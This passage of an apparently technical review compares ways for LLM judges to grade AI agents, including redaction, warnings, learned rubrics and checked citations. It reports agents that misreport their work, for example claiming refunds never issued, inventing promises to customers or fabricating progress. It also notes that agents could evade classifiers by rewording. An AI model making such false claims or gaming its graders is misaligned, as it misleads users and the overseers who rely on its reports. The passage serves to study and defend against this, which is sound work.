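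- Advani's labels required false successes to contain a confident phrase and no admission of failure, but set no such condition for true successes. The classifier could gain from recognising the phrases that defined the label.

Advani checked the last of these. Masking the 30 most important words and phrases lowered the AUROC from 0.940 to 0.939, and training on everything except the closing message gave an AUROC of 0.924. So the signal is spread throughout the transcript, although the training and test data in these checks shared tasks.

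Tests within a single domain give better evidence of a real signal, because a classifier can't benefit there from telling telecom runs apart from the rest. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, averaged only 0.69. Advani raised this to 0.79 by adding 50 labelled examples of each class from the new domain, and to 0.83 with 100. So useful patterns exist, but a developer has to collect labelled runs from each new domain to use them.

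The classifiers are also easy to evade by rewording. In the rewriting test, the classifier's probability of false success rose above 0.5 in only 10 of the 50 runs whose messages now claimed success. It was right to flag these 10, because a failed run that claims success is a false success, though Advani presents them as errors caused by the new wording. It apparently missed the other 40, which is the greater worry. An agent trained against such a classifier could learn to avoid the telltale words without doing any more of the work.

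### What the judge loses

*Gaming the Judge* also tested hiding web agents' original, unmanipulated reasoning from the judges. Without it, the judges recognised fewer true successes. The largest drop was for o4-mini, whose recall fell 13 points from 80%. Precision hardly improved, and F1 fell across the judges tested.

The published rates imply that the data contained 440 successful and 360 failed runs. On those counts, hiding the reasoning made o4-mini wrongly reject about 57 more successful runs. It had wrongly passed only 23 failed runs when it could read the reasoning, so it would have been less accurate overall even if hiding the reasoning had eliminated all 23 of those errors.

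The likely reason is that web actions are hard to interpret on their own. An entry such as "click 147" identifies a button by number, and the agent's note beside it may be the only text that explains what the button does. The researchers conclude that hiding the reasoning, like warning the judge about it, mostly makes the judge stricter and does little to help it tell real progress from invented progress. Their test doesn't show whether hiding a closing message makes the judge less accurate, because it removed the reasoning but apparently left the agent's final answer among the actions.

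The loss can be much smaller when the judge has good evidence of another kind. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 phone-agent runs with human verdicts. They gave a judge three screenshots from each run, with and without the agent's reasoning:

| Judge model and other evidence | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
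|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, screenshots | 87.1% | 88.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, screenshots and lists of screen elements | 86.7% | 89.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, screenshots | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, screenshots and lists of screen elements | 84.1% | 84.1% |

With 48 smaller phone screenshots and none of the agent's reasoning, GPT-5 mini reached 90.8%, better than in any of the three-screenshot versions. For this judge, the extra screenshots more than made up for the missing reasoning. A developer who wants to hide the reasoning could try giving the judge more screenshots first.

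Keeping the closing message and hiding everything else is much worse. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk, scripted 100 correct runs and made 300 faulty ones by changing a single step. In 200 of the faulty runs, the agent's reply was the same as in the correct run. For example, the agent might pay a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs exactly as often because it was reading the same text.

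When the same model read the whole run, including the reply, and was told to check each step, it caught all 200 faulty runs and raised no false alarms on the 100 correct ones. So a confident reply need not mislead a judge that examines the log. These cases were much easier than Advani's, because each faulty run differed from a correct one in a single step and the judge had the desk's written procedure.

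Another 50 faults were promises to the customer that the agent had invented. The judge that checked each step caught only nine of them. Without the closing message, it could have caught them only by luck, because the promises appeared nowhere else. Removing that message would also hide any false statement the agent made to the customer.

### Keeping the answer and cutting the claims about it

When a user asks a question, the judge needs to see the agent's answer. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which describes the training of agents that operate a computer, divides its simulated tasks accordingly. If a task only requires reading, the agent's final answer is compared with one prepared in advance. If the task requires a change, a program compares the database before and after the run, and a judge decides whether the difference is the intended one, without using the agent's closing message.

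Many tasks require the agent to both do something and report an answer. A customer may ask an agent to change a booking and say how much the change saved. The agent might reply: "You saved $120. I checked every fare and updated your booking successfully." The customer asked for the amount saved, but not for the agent's assurance that it did the work properly. A developer could keep the first sentence and cut the second, either by having the agent put its answer in a separate field or by having another model extract it. The amount would still need checking against the fares in the log, since it could also be false.

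An agent's reasoning can also be filtered, but it matters which parts are kept. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a judge for agents that operate apps through the screen. Before the judge starts, a language model summarises the agent's reasoning, keeping what the agent observed and did and discarding its plans and its diagnoses of errors. This removes a lot of noise while keeping the explanations needed to understand a click. But the summary would also keep false observations, such as "the filter is now active" when it is not. Invented statements of this kind were the most effective form of manipulation in *Gaming the Judge*. The discarded plans rarely claim that anything has happened.

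Xu makes the cut separately for each requirement. In what Xu calls least-privilege judging, a judge checking whether a woman drinks from a mug sees only the video frames, and a judge checking whether the agent wrote a plan first sees only the log. To test this, Xu used 109 generated clips. In 59 of them the requested event was missing, usually because the person started the action and never finished it. This table shows the share of those failed clips that each judge passed, first with the frames alone and then with a log reporting that everything had worked:

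| Judge | Frames only | Frames and log |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19% | 90% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10% | 10% |

The last two judges saw only 34 and 10 of the failed clips, so their figures are rough, but they still differ greatly from those of the open-weight Qwen judges. Ability to read the frames doesn't explain the gap, since the judges made similar numbers of mistakes when given the frames alone. Redaction made a large difference to judges that relied on the log and almost none to those that already ignored it. A developer who doesn't know which kind of judge they have can still use redaction as a precaution.

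Hiding the log from visual checks helped far more here than hiding prose did in Advani's study, and the AUROC example above shows why. The frames were enough for the judge to separate most good clips from bad ones, but the log pushed nearly all of them over the pass threshold. In Advani's runs, the judges separated true and false successes poorly whatever they read, so hiding the prose could do little to improve their accuracy.

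Xu also simulated a loop in which an agent makes a new clip whenever the judge rejects the last one. If the judge passes a share α of failed clips at the start, those clips never go back for repair, so at most 1 − α of the failed clips can end up correct. When given a log with only the plan and a success status, the 8-billion-parameter judge passed 72% of 36 failed clips, and 28% ended up correct. When given only the frames, it passed 14%, and 86% ended up correct. The average cost of a run tripled because the agent had to remake the failed clips that the judge had passed when given the log.

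The judges lost little accuracy on requirements about the process. Given only the log, the same judge was right in 89% to 100% of cases on four such requirements, compared with 93% to 100% when it also saw the frames. Text inside the video has to be handled separately. When Xu burned a subtitle describing the missing event into the frames, the judge passed 50% of the failed clips, and blurring detected text brought that rate back down to 14%.

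For the airline agent, the same method would split the refund request into two checks. One judge would read the tool calls and results, without the agent's prose, and decide whether the refund went through. Another would read the closing message and decide only whether it told the customer the amount. Only the second judge would see the agent's claim, so the agent could no longer earn credit for the refund just by claiming it. Neither judge alone could tell whether the amount in the message matched the amount refunded, because that requires both the message and the log.

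## Does it help to tell the judge to distrust the agent?

A developer can leave an agent's self-report visible, to keep the information in it, and tell the judge not to trust it. In *Gaming the Judge*, such a warning removed between about 11% and 60% of the effect of invented progress, but the judges also recognised fewer true successes. A judge with a detailed procedure for comparing claims with screenshots did better, though much of its low false positive rate came from using a stronger model.

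### A two-sentence warning

The researchers added two sentences to the judge's ordinary prompt. One required the judge to base its decision on the agent's actions and the screenshots. The other told it not to trust the agent's thoughts blindly, because they could be wrong or misleading. This table shows how many percentage points fabricated progress added to the false positive rate with each prompt:

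| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 7.5 | 3 |
| Pixtral-12B | 36 | 32 |

The warning helped the weakest judge least. Pixtral-12B, a small open-weight model, passed 42% of failed runs even with their original reasoning, compared with 29% for GPT-4o. If the warning didn't change GPT-4o's 29% rate, the model would still pass about 47% of failed runs when their reasoning claimed invented progress.

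The researchers also tried WebJudge's method, in which a model first lists the key points that a successful run must cover. They had each judge write its own list and showed the judge every screenshot. This made some judges harder to mislead, but less consistently than the warning did. With either method, several judges' false positive rates still rose by ten points or more. WebJudge's instructions are also strict in general. For example, a run fails if its price filter is slightly wider than the user asked for.

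### More judging time

Another approach is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. With GPT-4o, going from 4 votes to 32 cut the effect of fabricated progress from about 93% to 84%. These must be relative increases, because a pass rate for failed runs that starts at 29% can't rise by 93 points. From that starting rate, the rise shrank only from about 27 points to 25, a much smaller reduction than the two-sentence warning achieved.

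Voting can correct random errors but not a mistake the judge makes every time. Mohammadi found the same limit with three votes per run on the simulated support desk. Judging time rose from 10.4 to 30.2 seconds per run, with no measurable gain. The majority vote missed 42 of the 50 replies containing an invented promise, and in 32 of those 42, none of the three votes flagged the run.

Longer reasoning helped more. When *Gaming the Judge* raised Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, the relative increase from fabricated progress fell from about 36% to 22%, and the increase from rewrites that only sounded competent fell from 23% to 12%. Budgets above 8,000 tokens gave less benefit.

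Across the judges, methods that made a judge harder to mislead also tended to lower its recall of true successes. Warning the judge or hiding the reasoning cut the flip rate by up to 30% to 40% in relative terms, but recall fell by 10 to 20 points. On the 440 successful runs in the data, even a 10-point loss means 44 more wrongly rejected runs. For GPT-4o, the warning's nine-point benefit would prevent about 32 false passes among the 360 failed runs, and only if all of those runs contained invented progress. The warning may also have stopped some false passes on ordinary runs.

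### Stricter or more discerning?

A judge can pass fewer failed runs because it has become better at recognising them, or because it now passes fewer runs of every kind. Suppose a judge reads 100 successful runs and 100 failed ones before and after a developer adds a warning:

| Judge | Successes passed | Failures passed | Difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 90 | 40 | 50 | 75% |
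| After, if only stricter | 75 | 25 | 50 | 75% |
| After, if more discerning | 90 | 25 | 65 | 82.5% |

The stricter judge wrongly passes 15 fewer of every 100 failed runs, but it also wrongly rejects 15 more of every 100 successful ones. Whether this improves accuracy depends on how often the agent succeeds. Accuracy rises from 66% to 75% if 20% of runs succeed, but falls from 84% to 75% if 80% do.

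Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, separate the two effects with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals. Let H be the share of failed runs that the judge rejects and F the share of successful runs that it rejects. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

measures discernment, and

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

measures how much doubt the judge needs before it rejects a run. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A lower c means a stricter judge. In the example, the warning moves c from 0.51 to 0, while d′ falls slightly, from 1.53 to 1.35. By this measure the judge has become stricter and, if anything, a little less discerning.

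*Gaming the Judge* suggests that its countermeasures may mostly have had this effect. Prompt wording can move a judge's threshold. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four models that label items as safe or unsafe. Changing the rubric from strict to lenient wording reversed between 32% and 70.5% of their verdicts, and at least 99% of the reversals went from unsafe to safe.

Comparing two prompts by their false positive rates alone is therefore risky. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) shows that one judge can catch more errors than another at its default threshold and still do worse at every matching threshold. The paper recommends asking each judge for a graded score, applying a range of thresholds to it, and comparing the resulting curves. Advani's checklist and turn-by-turn prompts made little difference to AUROC, which summarises such a curve in one number.

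Mohammadi measured more directly how well a judge tells correct runs from faulty ones, by taking the share of faulty runs it flagged and subtracting the share it flagged of the correct versions of those runs. A judge with 8 billion parameters, told to check each step, caught 99% of the faults. But it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 correct ones, so the difference was about zero.

Instructions can also make a judge better at telling faulty runs from correct ones. Mohammadi gave a larger model, with 14 billion parameters, the full record of every run and changed only what it was asked to do. Of 200 faults that left the agent's reply unchanged, the model caught 69% when asked to judge the reply and 100% when told to check each step. It raised no false alarms on the matching correct runs with either instruction. Telling the judge to check each step gave it a specific task, which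 may help more than a general warning.

### Suspicion of correct work

A distrustful judge may also mark an agent down for describing its work at length. Chen and colleagues had five models review restaurant recommendations. In one task, a user wanted an affordable French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. The judge saw the candidate restaurants, some customer reviews and the assistant's recommendation. The researchers warned the judge that the assistant was sometimes wrong and told it to verify claims against the evidence.

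The researchers kept the recommendation and reviews the same but varied the assistant's account of its work. Some versions had no account. In the most elaborate one, the assistant discussed each criterion and claimed to have re-examined the evidence for one of them. When the recommendation was wrong, this was the criterion the restaurant failed to meet.

That false claim didn't fool the judges, which rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations whatever the account said. But three of them rejected far more correct recommendations when the account was elaborate:

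| Judge | No account | Most elaborate account | Most elaborate account, reviews labelled by restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 30% |

When the judges were told to distrust the agent, their false rejection rate rose from 39% to 60%, averaged over all five. Their ability to tell good work from bad barely changed (d′ went from 2.42 to 2.68), but they became more inclined to reject work of either kind (c fell from −0.94 to −1.58). Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 changed much less than the other three judges.

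The last column suggests a simple improvement, which is to name the restaurant in each review. The original reviews didn't do this, and in about 60% of the false rejections, the judge's stated reason was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. Adding the names eliminated that complaint, but false rejections by these three judges still rose as the account became more detailed.

All the judges were told to be careful, so the experiment can't show how much of their suspicion came from that instruction. The errors were also easy to find, because a short review on the same page always exposed them. A web judge may have to find the same kind of evidence in dozens of screenshots.

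### How the Universal Verifier weighs a claim

The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built at Microsoft Research, replaces a general warning with a fixed procedure. Suppose a user asks an agent to look up which men's face wash GQ or Men's Health rates highest and to buy it on Amazon. The verifier then works roughly as follows:

1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone. Here the criteria are to identify the face wash, find it on Amazon and take it through the purchase process. In an early version, a single call wrote the rubric and scored the run, and it tended to write criteria that suited what the agent had done.
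2. A model scores the rubric using only the text record of the agent's actions.
3. A model rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, and the system keeps the most relevant ones for each.
4. A model examines those screenshots and notes what they show about each criterion.
5. A model scores the rubric again with this evidence. Where a screenshot conflicts with the agent's words, the screenshot decides. In this run the agent lost a point for writing the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron".
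6. Separate checks look for things the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in the cart, and decide whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The verifier compares the two rounds of scores because a judge that sees the screenshots from the start may use them to support a claim that the agent had no basis for making.

The procedure counts only some unsupported claims against the agent. Claims that contradict a screenshot count against it. For example, one agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a score by 6.2%, but the page it was viewing gave 2.8%. Invented facts also count against the agent, such as a price that appears in no screenshot. WebVoyager's judge would accept that price. But the Universal Verifier accepts "no online booking available" if the agent looked at the relevant pages and none of them offered booking.

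All this takes many more model calls than a single prompt. A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65 calls, although most can run at the same time.

### How much of the gain comes from discounting?

Rosset and colleagues tested the Universal Verifier on 246 runs by a small web agent, Fara-7B. In-house experts labelled 140 of them, and annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled the other 106. On the experts' set, WebVoyager's judge passed 45% of the failed runs, WebJudge passed 22% and the Universal Verifier passed 1%. On the Browserbase set, the rates were 60%, 40% and 8%.

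These judges ran on different models. The following table groups the results on the 140 runs by model, using the researchers' additional tests. The last column is the difference between the two pass rates, as in the worked example:

| Model | Judge | Failures passed | Successes passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | WebVoyager | 45% | 76% | 31 |
| GPT-4o | Universal Verifier | 36% | 88% | 52 |
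| o4-mini | WebJudge | 22% | 67% | 45 |
| o4-mini | Universal Verifier | 15% | 75% | 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | WebVoyager | 10% | 56% | 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | WebJudge | 7% | 43% | 36 |
| GPT-5.2 | Universal Verifier | 1% | 68% | 67 |

The Universal Verifier was better than the other judges at telling successful runs from failed ones on every model, but its near-zero false positive rate depended heavily on GPT-5.2. On GPT-4o, it passed 36% of failed runs, despite its rule to trust screenshots over the agent's words. Switching WebVoyager's judge to GPT-5.2 closed 35 of the 44 percentage points between its original false positive rate and the Universal Verifier's. The switch also made that judge reject many more successful runs, and it made WebJudge stricter without making it better at telling success from failure. The Universal Verifier's design avoided many of these wrong rejections.

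Discounting is only one part of that design. Rosset and colleagues credit the rubric with roughly half of the improvement in agreement with human labels, but much of the work on the rubric was unrelated to distrust. For example, they removed criteria for things the user never asked for, which had made successful runs look like failures. The verifier also selects screenshots more carefully and checks for side effects. The researchers attribute the gains to all the changes together and did not test the rule about conflicting evidence on its own, so its contribution is unknown.

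The comparison with WebJudge shows that a judge can read the agent's claims and still have a low false positive rate. The Universal Verifier reads the agent's final answer, yet on the same model it passed fewer failed runs than WebJudge, which never reads it.

The verifier probably scores better against both sets of labels than it would on new runs, because the researchers developed it over 32 rounds of changes that they checked against the 140 runs. The published rates imply that only 59 of those runs failed, so even a judge that passed none of them could have an underlying false positive rate of about 6%.

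The problem with the other 106 runs is that annotators set the final labels after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasoning. They changed 34 outcome judgments, 31 of them from success to failure in agreement with the verifier. Against their original labels, the verifier still passed only 5% of failures, but it rejected 62% of successes, compared with about a third under the final labels.

Some of the changes were clearly corrections. One annotator had credited an agent with finding the services offered at several parcel shops, then rechecked the screenshots and saw that none of them listed those services. Because the earlier labels contain errors and the later ones may be biased, the verifier's true recall probably lies between the two results.

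### Learning a rubric from a judge's mistakes

A developer who has some runs with known outcomes can use them to improve the judge's instructions. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) present a version of this called RubricForge in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*.

The system starts with a generic rubric and has a judge grade a few labelled runs. A model then reads the runs the judge got wrong, along with their true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric to describe what the judge should have noticed. The system tests each new rubric on a separate set of runs, repeats the process and keeps the rubric whose grades best match the known outcomes. The judge's weights never change, and the finished rubric needs only one call per run.

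For τ-bench, Quinn and colleagues used 85 runs to write rubrics, 26 to choose between them and 62 from other tasks for the final test. The winning rubric had five criteria, including that the agent must fulfil the request with the user's explicit confirmation and call its tools without errors. On the test runs, the judge, a model with 7 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Instructions | Failed runs passed (of 52) | Successful runs passed (of 10) |
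|---|---|---|
| Generic rubric | 9 | 2 |
| Learned rubric | 6 | 2 |
| Generic rubric and four labelled examples | 17 | 3 |

The learned rubric caught three more false successes without wrongly rejecting any more real ones. In one of the three, a booking tool returned an error because the payment amount didn't add up, but the airline agent told the customer the booking had gone through. In another, the agent described the savings from a downgrade it never made.

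When told to distrust the agent, the judge passed six failed runs instead of nine, which is a drop of a third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as about half. The drop could easily be due to chance. All three changed verdicts went the same way, which would happen a quarter of the time if each direction were equally likely. On WebShop, a simulated online store, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 of 47.

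The judge performed poorly with both rubrics. It recognised only two of the ten successes, and its scores ranked successes above failures no better than guessing would (AUROC 0.485 with the learned rubric and 0.5 with the generic one). A stronger judge might make better use of the learned criteria, but this experiment used the same small model as both agent and judge.

The method of choosing a rubric may also favour strict rubrics over ones that can tell successes from failures. Only 4 of the 26 runs used to choose the rubric were successes, so a rubric that failed every run would have agreed with 22 of the known outcomes. The winning rubric agreed with 20. Giving the successes as a group the same total weight as the failures would remove the advantage of rejecting everything.

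## What changes when every verdict must cite a tool output or a state reading?

Even a well-instructed judge can pass a run because the agent's message sounded right. To prevent this, a developer can require the judge to cite a tool output or a state reading for every verdict. This requirement alone has changed little in tests so far. SAURON, a judge from Scale AI, also checks each citation against its source. It caught 97% of the faults in a set of doctored runs, although reading the full trajectory contributes more to its accuracy than checking citations does.

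### Access, citation and checked citation

Suppose a judge is grading the airline agent that promised a refund and never issued it. If the judge has *access* to the evidence, it can look for the refund in the log, but it doesn't have to. If it must *cite* evidence, it has to name a source, such as "step 14: refund issued", but step 14 could be the agent's own message to the customer or a tool result that shows an error. With *checked citation*, a program or another model reads step 14 and rejects the citation if the step doesn't support the claim.

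Judges usually do better when they can use tools and inspect the agent's environment. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that had this access with judges that only read text. Access raised F1 by 0.13 on average, but only to 0.72.

But more evidence doesn't always help. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a judge did no better when it received the complete server logs in addition to the transcripts of agent runs. It missed the same 12 of 27 safety violations both times. With the logs, it missed 16 of 118 robustness problems instead of 15, and raised two false alarms on 50 clean runs instead of none. The benchmark therefore uses a program to check every criterion that its developers can write as a rule, and uses the judge only for the rest.

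### Requiring a citation

Brown and colleagues, whose false note about an expert's review overturned many correct verdicts, also tested ways to protect the judge. In one, the judge had to work out the task's requirements, cite something it had observed for each, and pass the run only if every requirement had such support. Brown and colleagues compared this with a one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews, and with a second model call that overturned any failing verdict that didn't cite a specific failure. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6:

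| Protection | Correct verdicts that the note overturned | Wrong verdicts that the note corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Required citations | 16% | 19% |
| Second call to audit failing verdicts | 16% | 29% |
| One-line warning | 5% | 12% |

The warning worked far better than the citations, although the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see. Citations might do better against an agent's false claim of success, because the rule required evidence for a pass but not for a fail. A judge could agree with a note claiming failure just by marking one requirement as unverified.

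Two cases Brown and colleagues describe show why citations often don't help. In one, the judge that wrongly failed the 200-row database migration listed six pieces of evidence. Five were accurate observations that supported a pass, and the sixth was the expert's opinion.

In the other case, the task was to analyse a company database with about 300,000 employees, but the agent made its own tables with 12 rows and analysed those. After reading a false note claiming success, a judge counted the rows in the agent's tables, found 12, and rated the work 95% complete. It had noticed that the agent created the data but called this a minor concern. Without the note, the same judge looked at the real tables and rated the work 25%. The misled judge's row counts were correct, so checking them would not have exposed the problem.

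A citation is also only as reliable as the material it points to. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025), a judge chose the best of ten runs by reading another model's descriptions of what changed at each step. Requiring the judge to cite these descriptions raised the score of the chosen runs from 59.1 to 60.2 with one agent and from 69.0 to 69.9 with another. But some descriptions were wrong. In one case, the agent set a photo's vibrancy to −17, and the describing model missed the minus sign.

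Results are slightly more encouraging for judges of written answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a judge look for errors in answers a model had written from source documents. When they numbered the source sentences and required a citation for each complaint, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and recall of real errors fell by only half a point. They made both changes at once, so the numbering may explain some of the improvement.

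A judge may write down the right evidence and still rule against it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) covers cases in which fact-checking judges listed the evidence for and against a claim, then gave a one-sided verdict even though the evidence was mixed. In most of these cases, the list included the evidence that the judge then ignored. Two open-weight judges listed it less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37.

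### What can a program check?

The easiest thing to check is whether a quotation exists. In *TenetBench* (2026), a judge looked for breaches of professional ethics in models' answers and had to quote the offending passage each time. The published figures for its 1,343 quotations break down as follows:

| Quotation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the answer exactly | 837 | 62% |
| Differs only in formatting | 288 | 21% |
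| Shortened or reordered | 133 | 10% |
| Not in the answer | 85 | 6% |

A program that required an exact match would catch all 85 invented quotations, but it would also reject 421 that came from the answer. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a slightly less strict program, which ignores differences in spacing and in the style of quotation marks and dashes. The quotation must still be one continuous passage of at least two words. The program then derives the verdict from the findings that passed its checks, so the model that writes the final explanation can't change the verdict.

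Programs can also check how a judge used its evidence. In *Delivered, Not Used* (2026), a program accepts a judge's answer only if the judge has opened and fully read every step it cites. The program in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) replaces a verdict with "not enough information" unless the judge has rated at least one passage as supporting that verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. This second check can catch a judge whose verdict contradicts its own ratings, but not one that consistently misreads a passage, because the same judge produces both.

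Deciding whether a real passage supports a claim usually takes another model, which can also be wrong. In *EG-GRPO* (2026), human annotators reviewed a model's judgments on 67 claims from ten search runs. The model was right about whether the retrieved information supported the claim in 91% of cases, and about which citation first supported it in 94%. With so few claims, the true rate behind the 91% could be from about 82% to 96%.

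A cited passage can be especially misleading when it is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered legal citations so that some pointed to the wrong page of the right case. Models that missed the error accepted the citation because the case was about the same subject. Asking them to check the cited page raised recall, but it also raised the false positive rate, so the gain may have come partly from the models being stricter overall. A judge evaluating an airline agent could make the same mistake by accepting a lookup of the refund policy as evidence that a refund was issued.

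### How SAURON checks a claim

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, which is designed to check that a source exists and that it supports the claim. In the paper's main example, a user asks a personal assistant to track February spending and update a report on a house fund. The agent replies only that it has updated the report. The trajectory contains 51 events, and the rubric has 30 criteria.

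First, a small model groups criteria that probably need the same evidence. For each group, a language model called the investigator searches for relevant events, files or stored values and opens the ones it needs, rather than reading the whole trajectory. Each search returns at most 20 matches by default, and no reply can exceed 24,000 characters. These limits keep costs down and let the investigator decide what to look at next as it learns more.

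When the investigator finds something useful, it submits a claim with a type of evidence and a source location. For example, if it claims that the stored savings goal is $20,000, the type is a match with a state value and the location is the field `budget.house_fund.goal`.

A separate component, the evidence verifier, fetches the content at that location. What happens next depends on the claim:

- If the verifier can't retrieve the source, it rejects the claim. In the example, this happens to a claim that the agent emailed the report.
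- If the claim is exact, like the $20,000 goal, a program compares it with the source.
- If the claim needs interpretation, a model decides whether the source fully supports it. An example is the claim that the report blames overspending on one-off Amazon purchases. This model sees only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's reasoning can't influence it.

The verifier returns rejected claims with a reason, and the investigator can correct them and try again. Once it has enough verified claims, it proposes a verdict. A last component, the finalizer, accepts the verdict only if the verified claims support it. Three of the criteria in the house-fund example work out like this:

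| Criterion | Source | What the investigator finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stored goal is $20,000 | State | $20,000 | Met |
| The saved Amazon total matches the account data | State and trajectory | $1,147 in the report, $1,832.48 in the account data | Unmet |
| The agent consulted the Chase account before reporting the total | Trajectory | The lookup came before the report | Met |

SAURON also requires verified evidence for a verdict that a criterion is unmet. If the investigator runs out of budget, SAURON marks the criterion unmet anyway and records that evidence was missing.

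Showing that something never happened takes extra care. A search may find no matches only because it used the wrong words. A program would go through every recorded call to establish that the airline agent never called the refund tool.

The agent's closing message remains available, but the investigator is instructed to use it as evidence of what the agent told the user, such as whether it stated the total, and not as sufficient proof that the agent did something. Unlike redaction, this keeps any answer the user asked for. However, the rule is partly an instruction to a model, like the warnings to distrust the agent. "The agent said it issued the refund" is a true claim with a real source, so the checker would accept it, and the finalizer would have to reject it as proof of a refund.

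### Results on human-labelled runs

Sanayei and colleagues compared SAURON with four other judges on 100 runs by a personal assistant based on Claude Opus 4.8. Human annotators had labelled 2,586 criteria, about 30% of them as unmet.

The strongest competitor was Gandalf, which Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*. It works on a copy of the agent's files, chooses which to open, and can run code. It returns the evidence it checked along with each verdict, but no separate component checks that the evidence supports the verdict. Archipelago compares snapshots of the state before and after the run. Autorubric grades each criterion from text alone. Agent-as-a-Judge follows a fixed procedure for finding and reading files, which its developers designed for coding tasks.

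All five judges ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and read the agent's final response. F1 here measures how well each judge found the unmet criteria:

| Judge | Other evidence | Unmet criteria marked met | Met criteria marked unmet | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | State and trajectory | 21 | 44 | 0.96 | $298 |
| Gandalf | State | 43 | 78 | 0.92 | $388 |
| Archipelago | Changes to the state | 60 | 64 | 0.92 | $2,058 |
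| Autorubric | None | 131 | 557 | 0.65 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | State and trajectory | 111 | 1,093 | 0.52 | $235 |

Agent-as-a-Judge had the same access as SAURON, yet it rejected well over half of the criteria the agent had met. Autorubric had little evidence besides the agent's self-report, and it wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected criteria far more often than the three best judges.

SAURON had the highest F1 on all eight models tested, and its lead over Gandalf averaged 0.03. But Gandalf couldn't read the trajectory in this comparison, so the lead doesn't measure the value of checked citations. Splitting the criteria helps separate the effect of checked citations from that of access to the trajectory. On the 411 criteria about the agent's process, such as whether it consulted an account before reporting a total, SAURON led by about 0.07 on average. On the 2,175 criteria about the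 outcome, where Gandalf could usually find the evidence too, it led by only about 0.02.

Autorubric's poor score is also partly due to what it could read. In their own tests, Dücker and colleagues gave it the full trajectory. On 24 runs by personal assistants, it reached an F1 of 0.934, close to Gandalf's 0.955, at less than a fifth of the cost. The runs and model were different, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, but Autorubric was much more competitive when it could read what the agent had done.

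SAURON cost about $3 per run with GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, grading 16 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, as Mehta and colleagues did when they trained their customer-support agent, would cost roughly $48,000. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it would cost about $1,250. SAURON's F1 with Luna was 0.91, and it marked 63 unmet criteria as met, compared with 21 with Sol.

### Results on doctored runs

For a second test, Sanayei and colleagues made 637 pairs of runs, each with one faulty run and one clean control. The 13 kinds of fault included a claim about an action the agent never took, a deleted tool call, and an error in place of a successful result. A judge that can't see the part that changed should give both runs in a pair the same verdict, so catching many faults means little if the judge flags as many clean runs.

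| Judge | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| SAURON | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric with trajectory | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf with trajectory | 74% | 7% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% |
| Archipelago | 58% | 50% |

Without the trajectory, Gandalf and Autorubric did little better than guessing, or worse. Both improved greatly with it, but a wide gap remained. Gandalf with the trajectory cost almost five times as much as SAURON because it received the whole record as text.

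Both judges failed badly when what the agent or its tools had reported conflicted with the state. In one kind of fault, the researchers changed a stored value but left the reported value alone. In another, they deleted a stored value that a tool had reported. The scores below subtract the false alarm rate from the share of faults caught, so zero is no better than guessing:

| Judge | Changed value | Deleted value |
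|---|---|---|
| SAURON | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Archipelago | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Gandalf with trajectory | −0.27 | −0.10 |
| Autorubric with trajectory | −0.94 | −0.20 |

Gandalf could have opened the state and seen the conflict. Over the whole test, it explored the environment less when it had the trajectory, so it spent an average of 66 seconds on each run instead of 140. I suspect that having a full written account of the run made the judge less likely to check the environment itself. If so, giving a judge more text could make it easier to fool in cases like the phantom refund.

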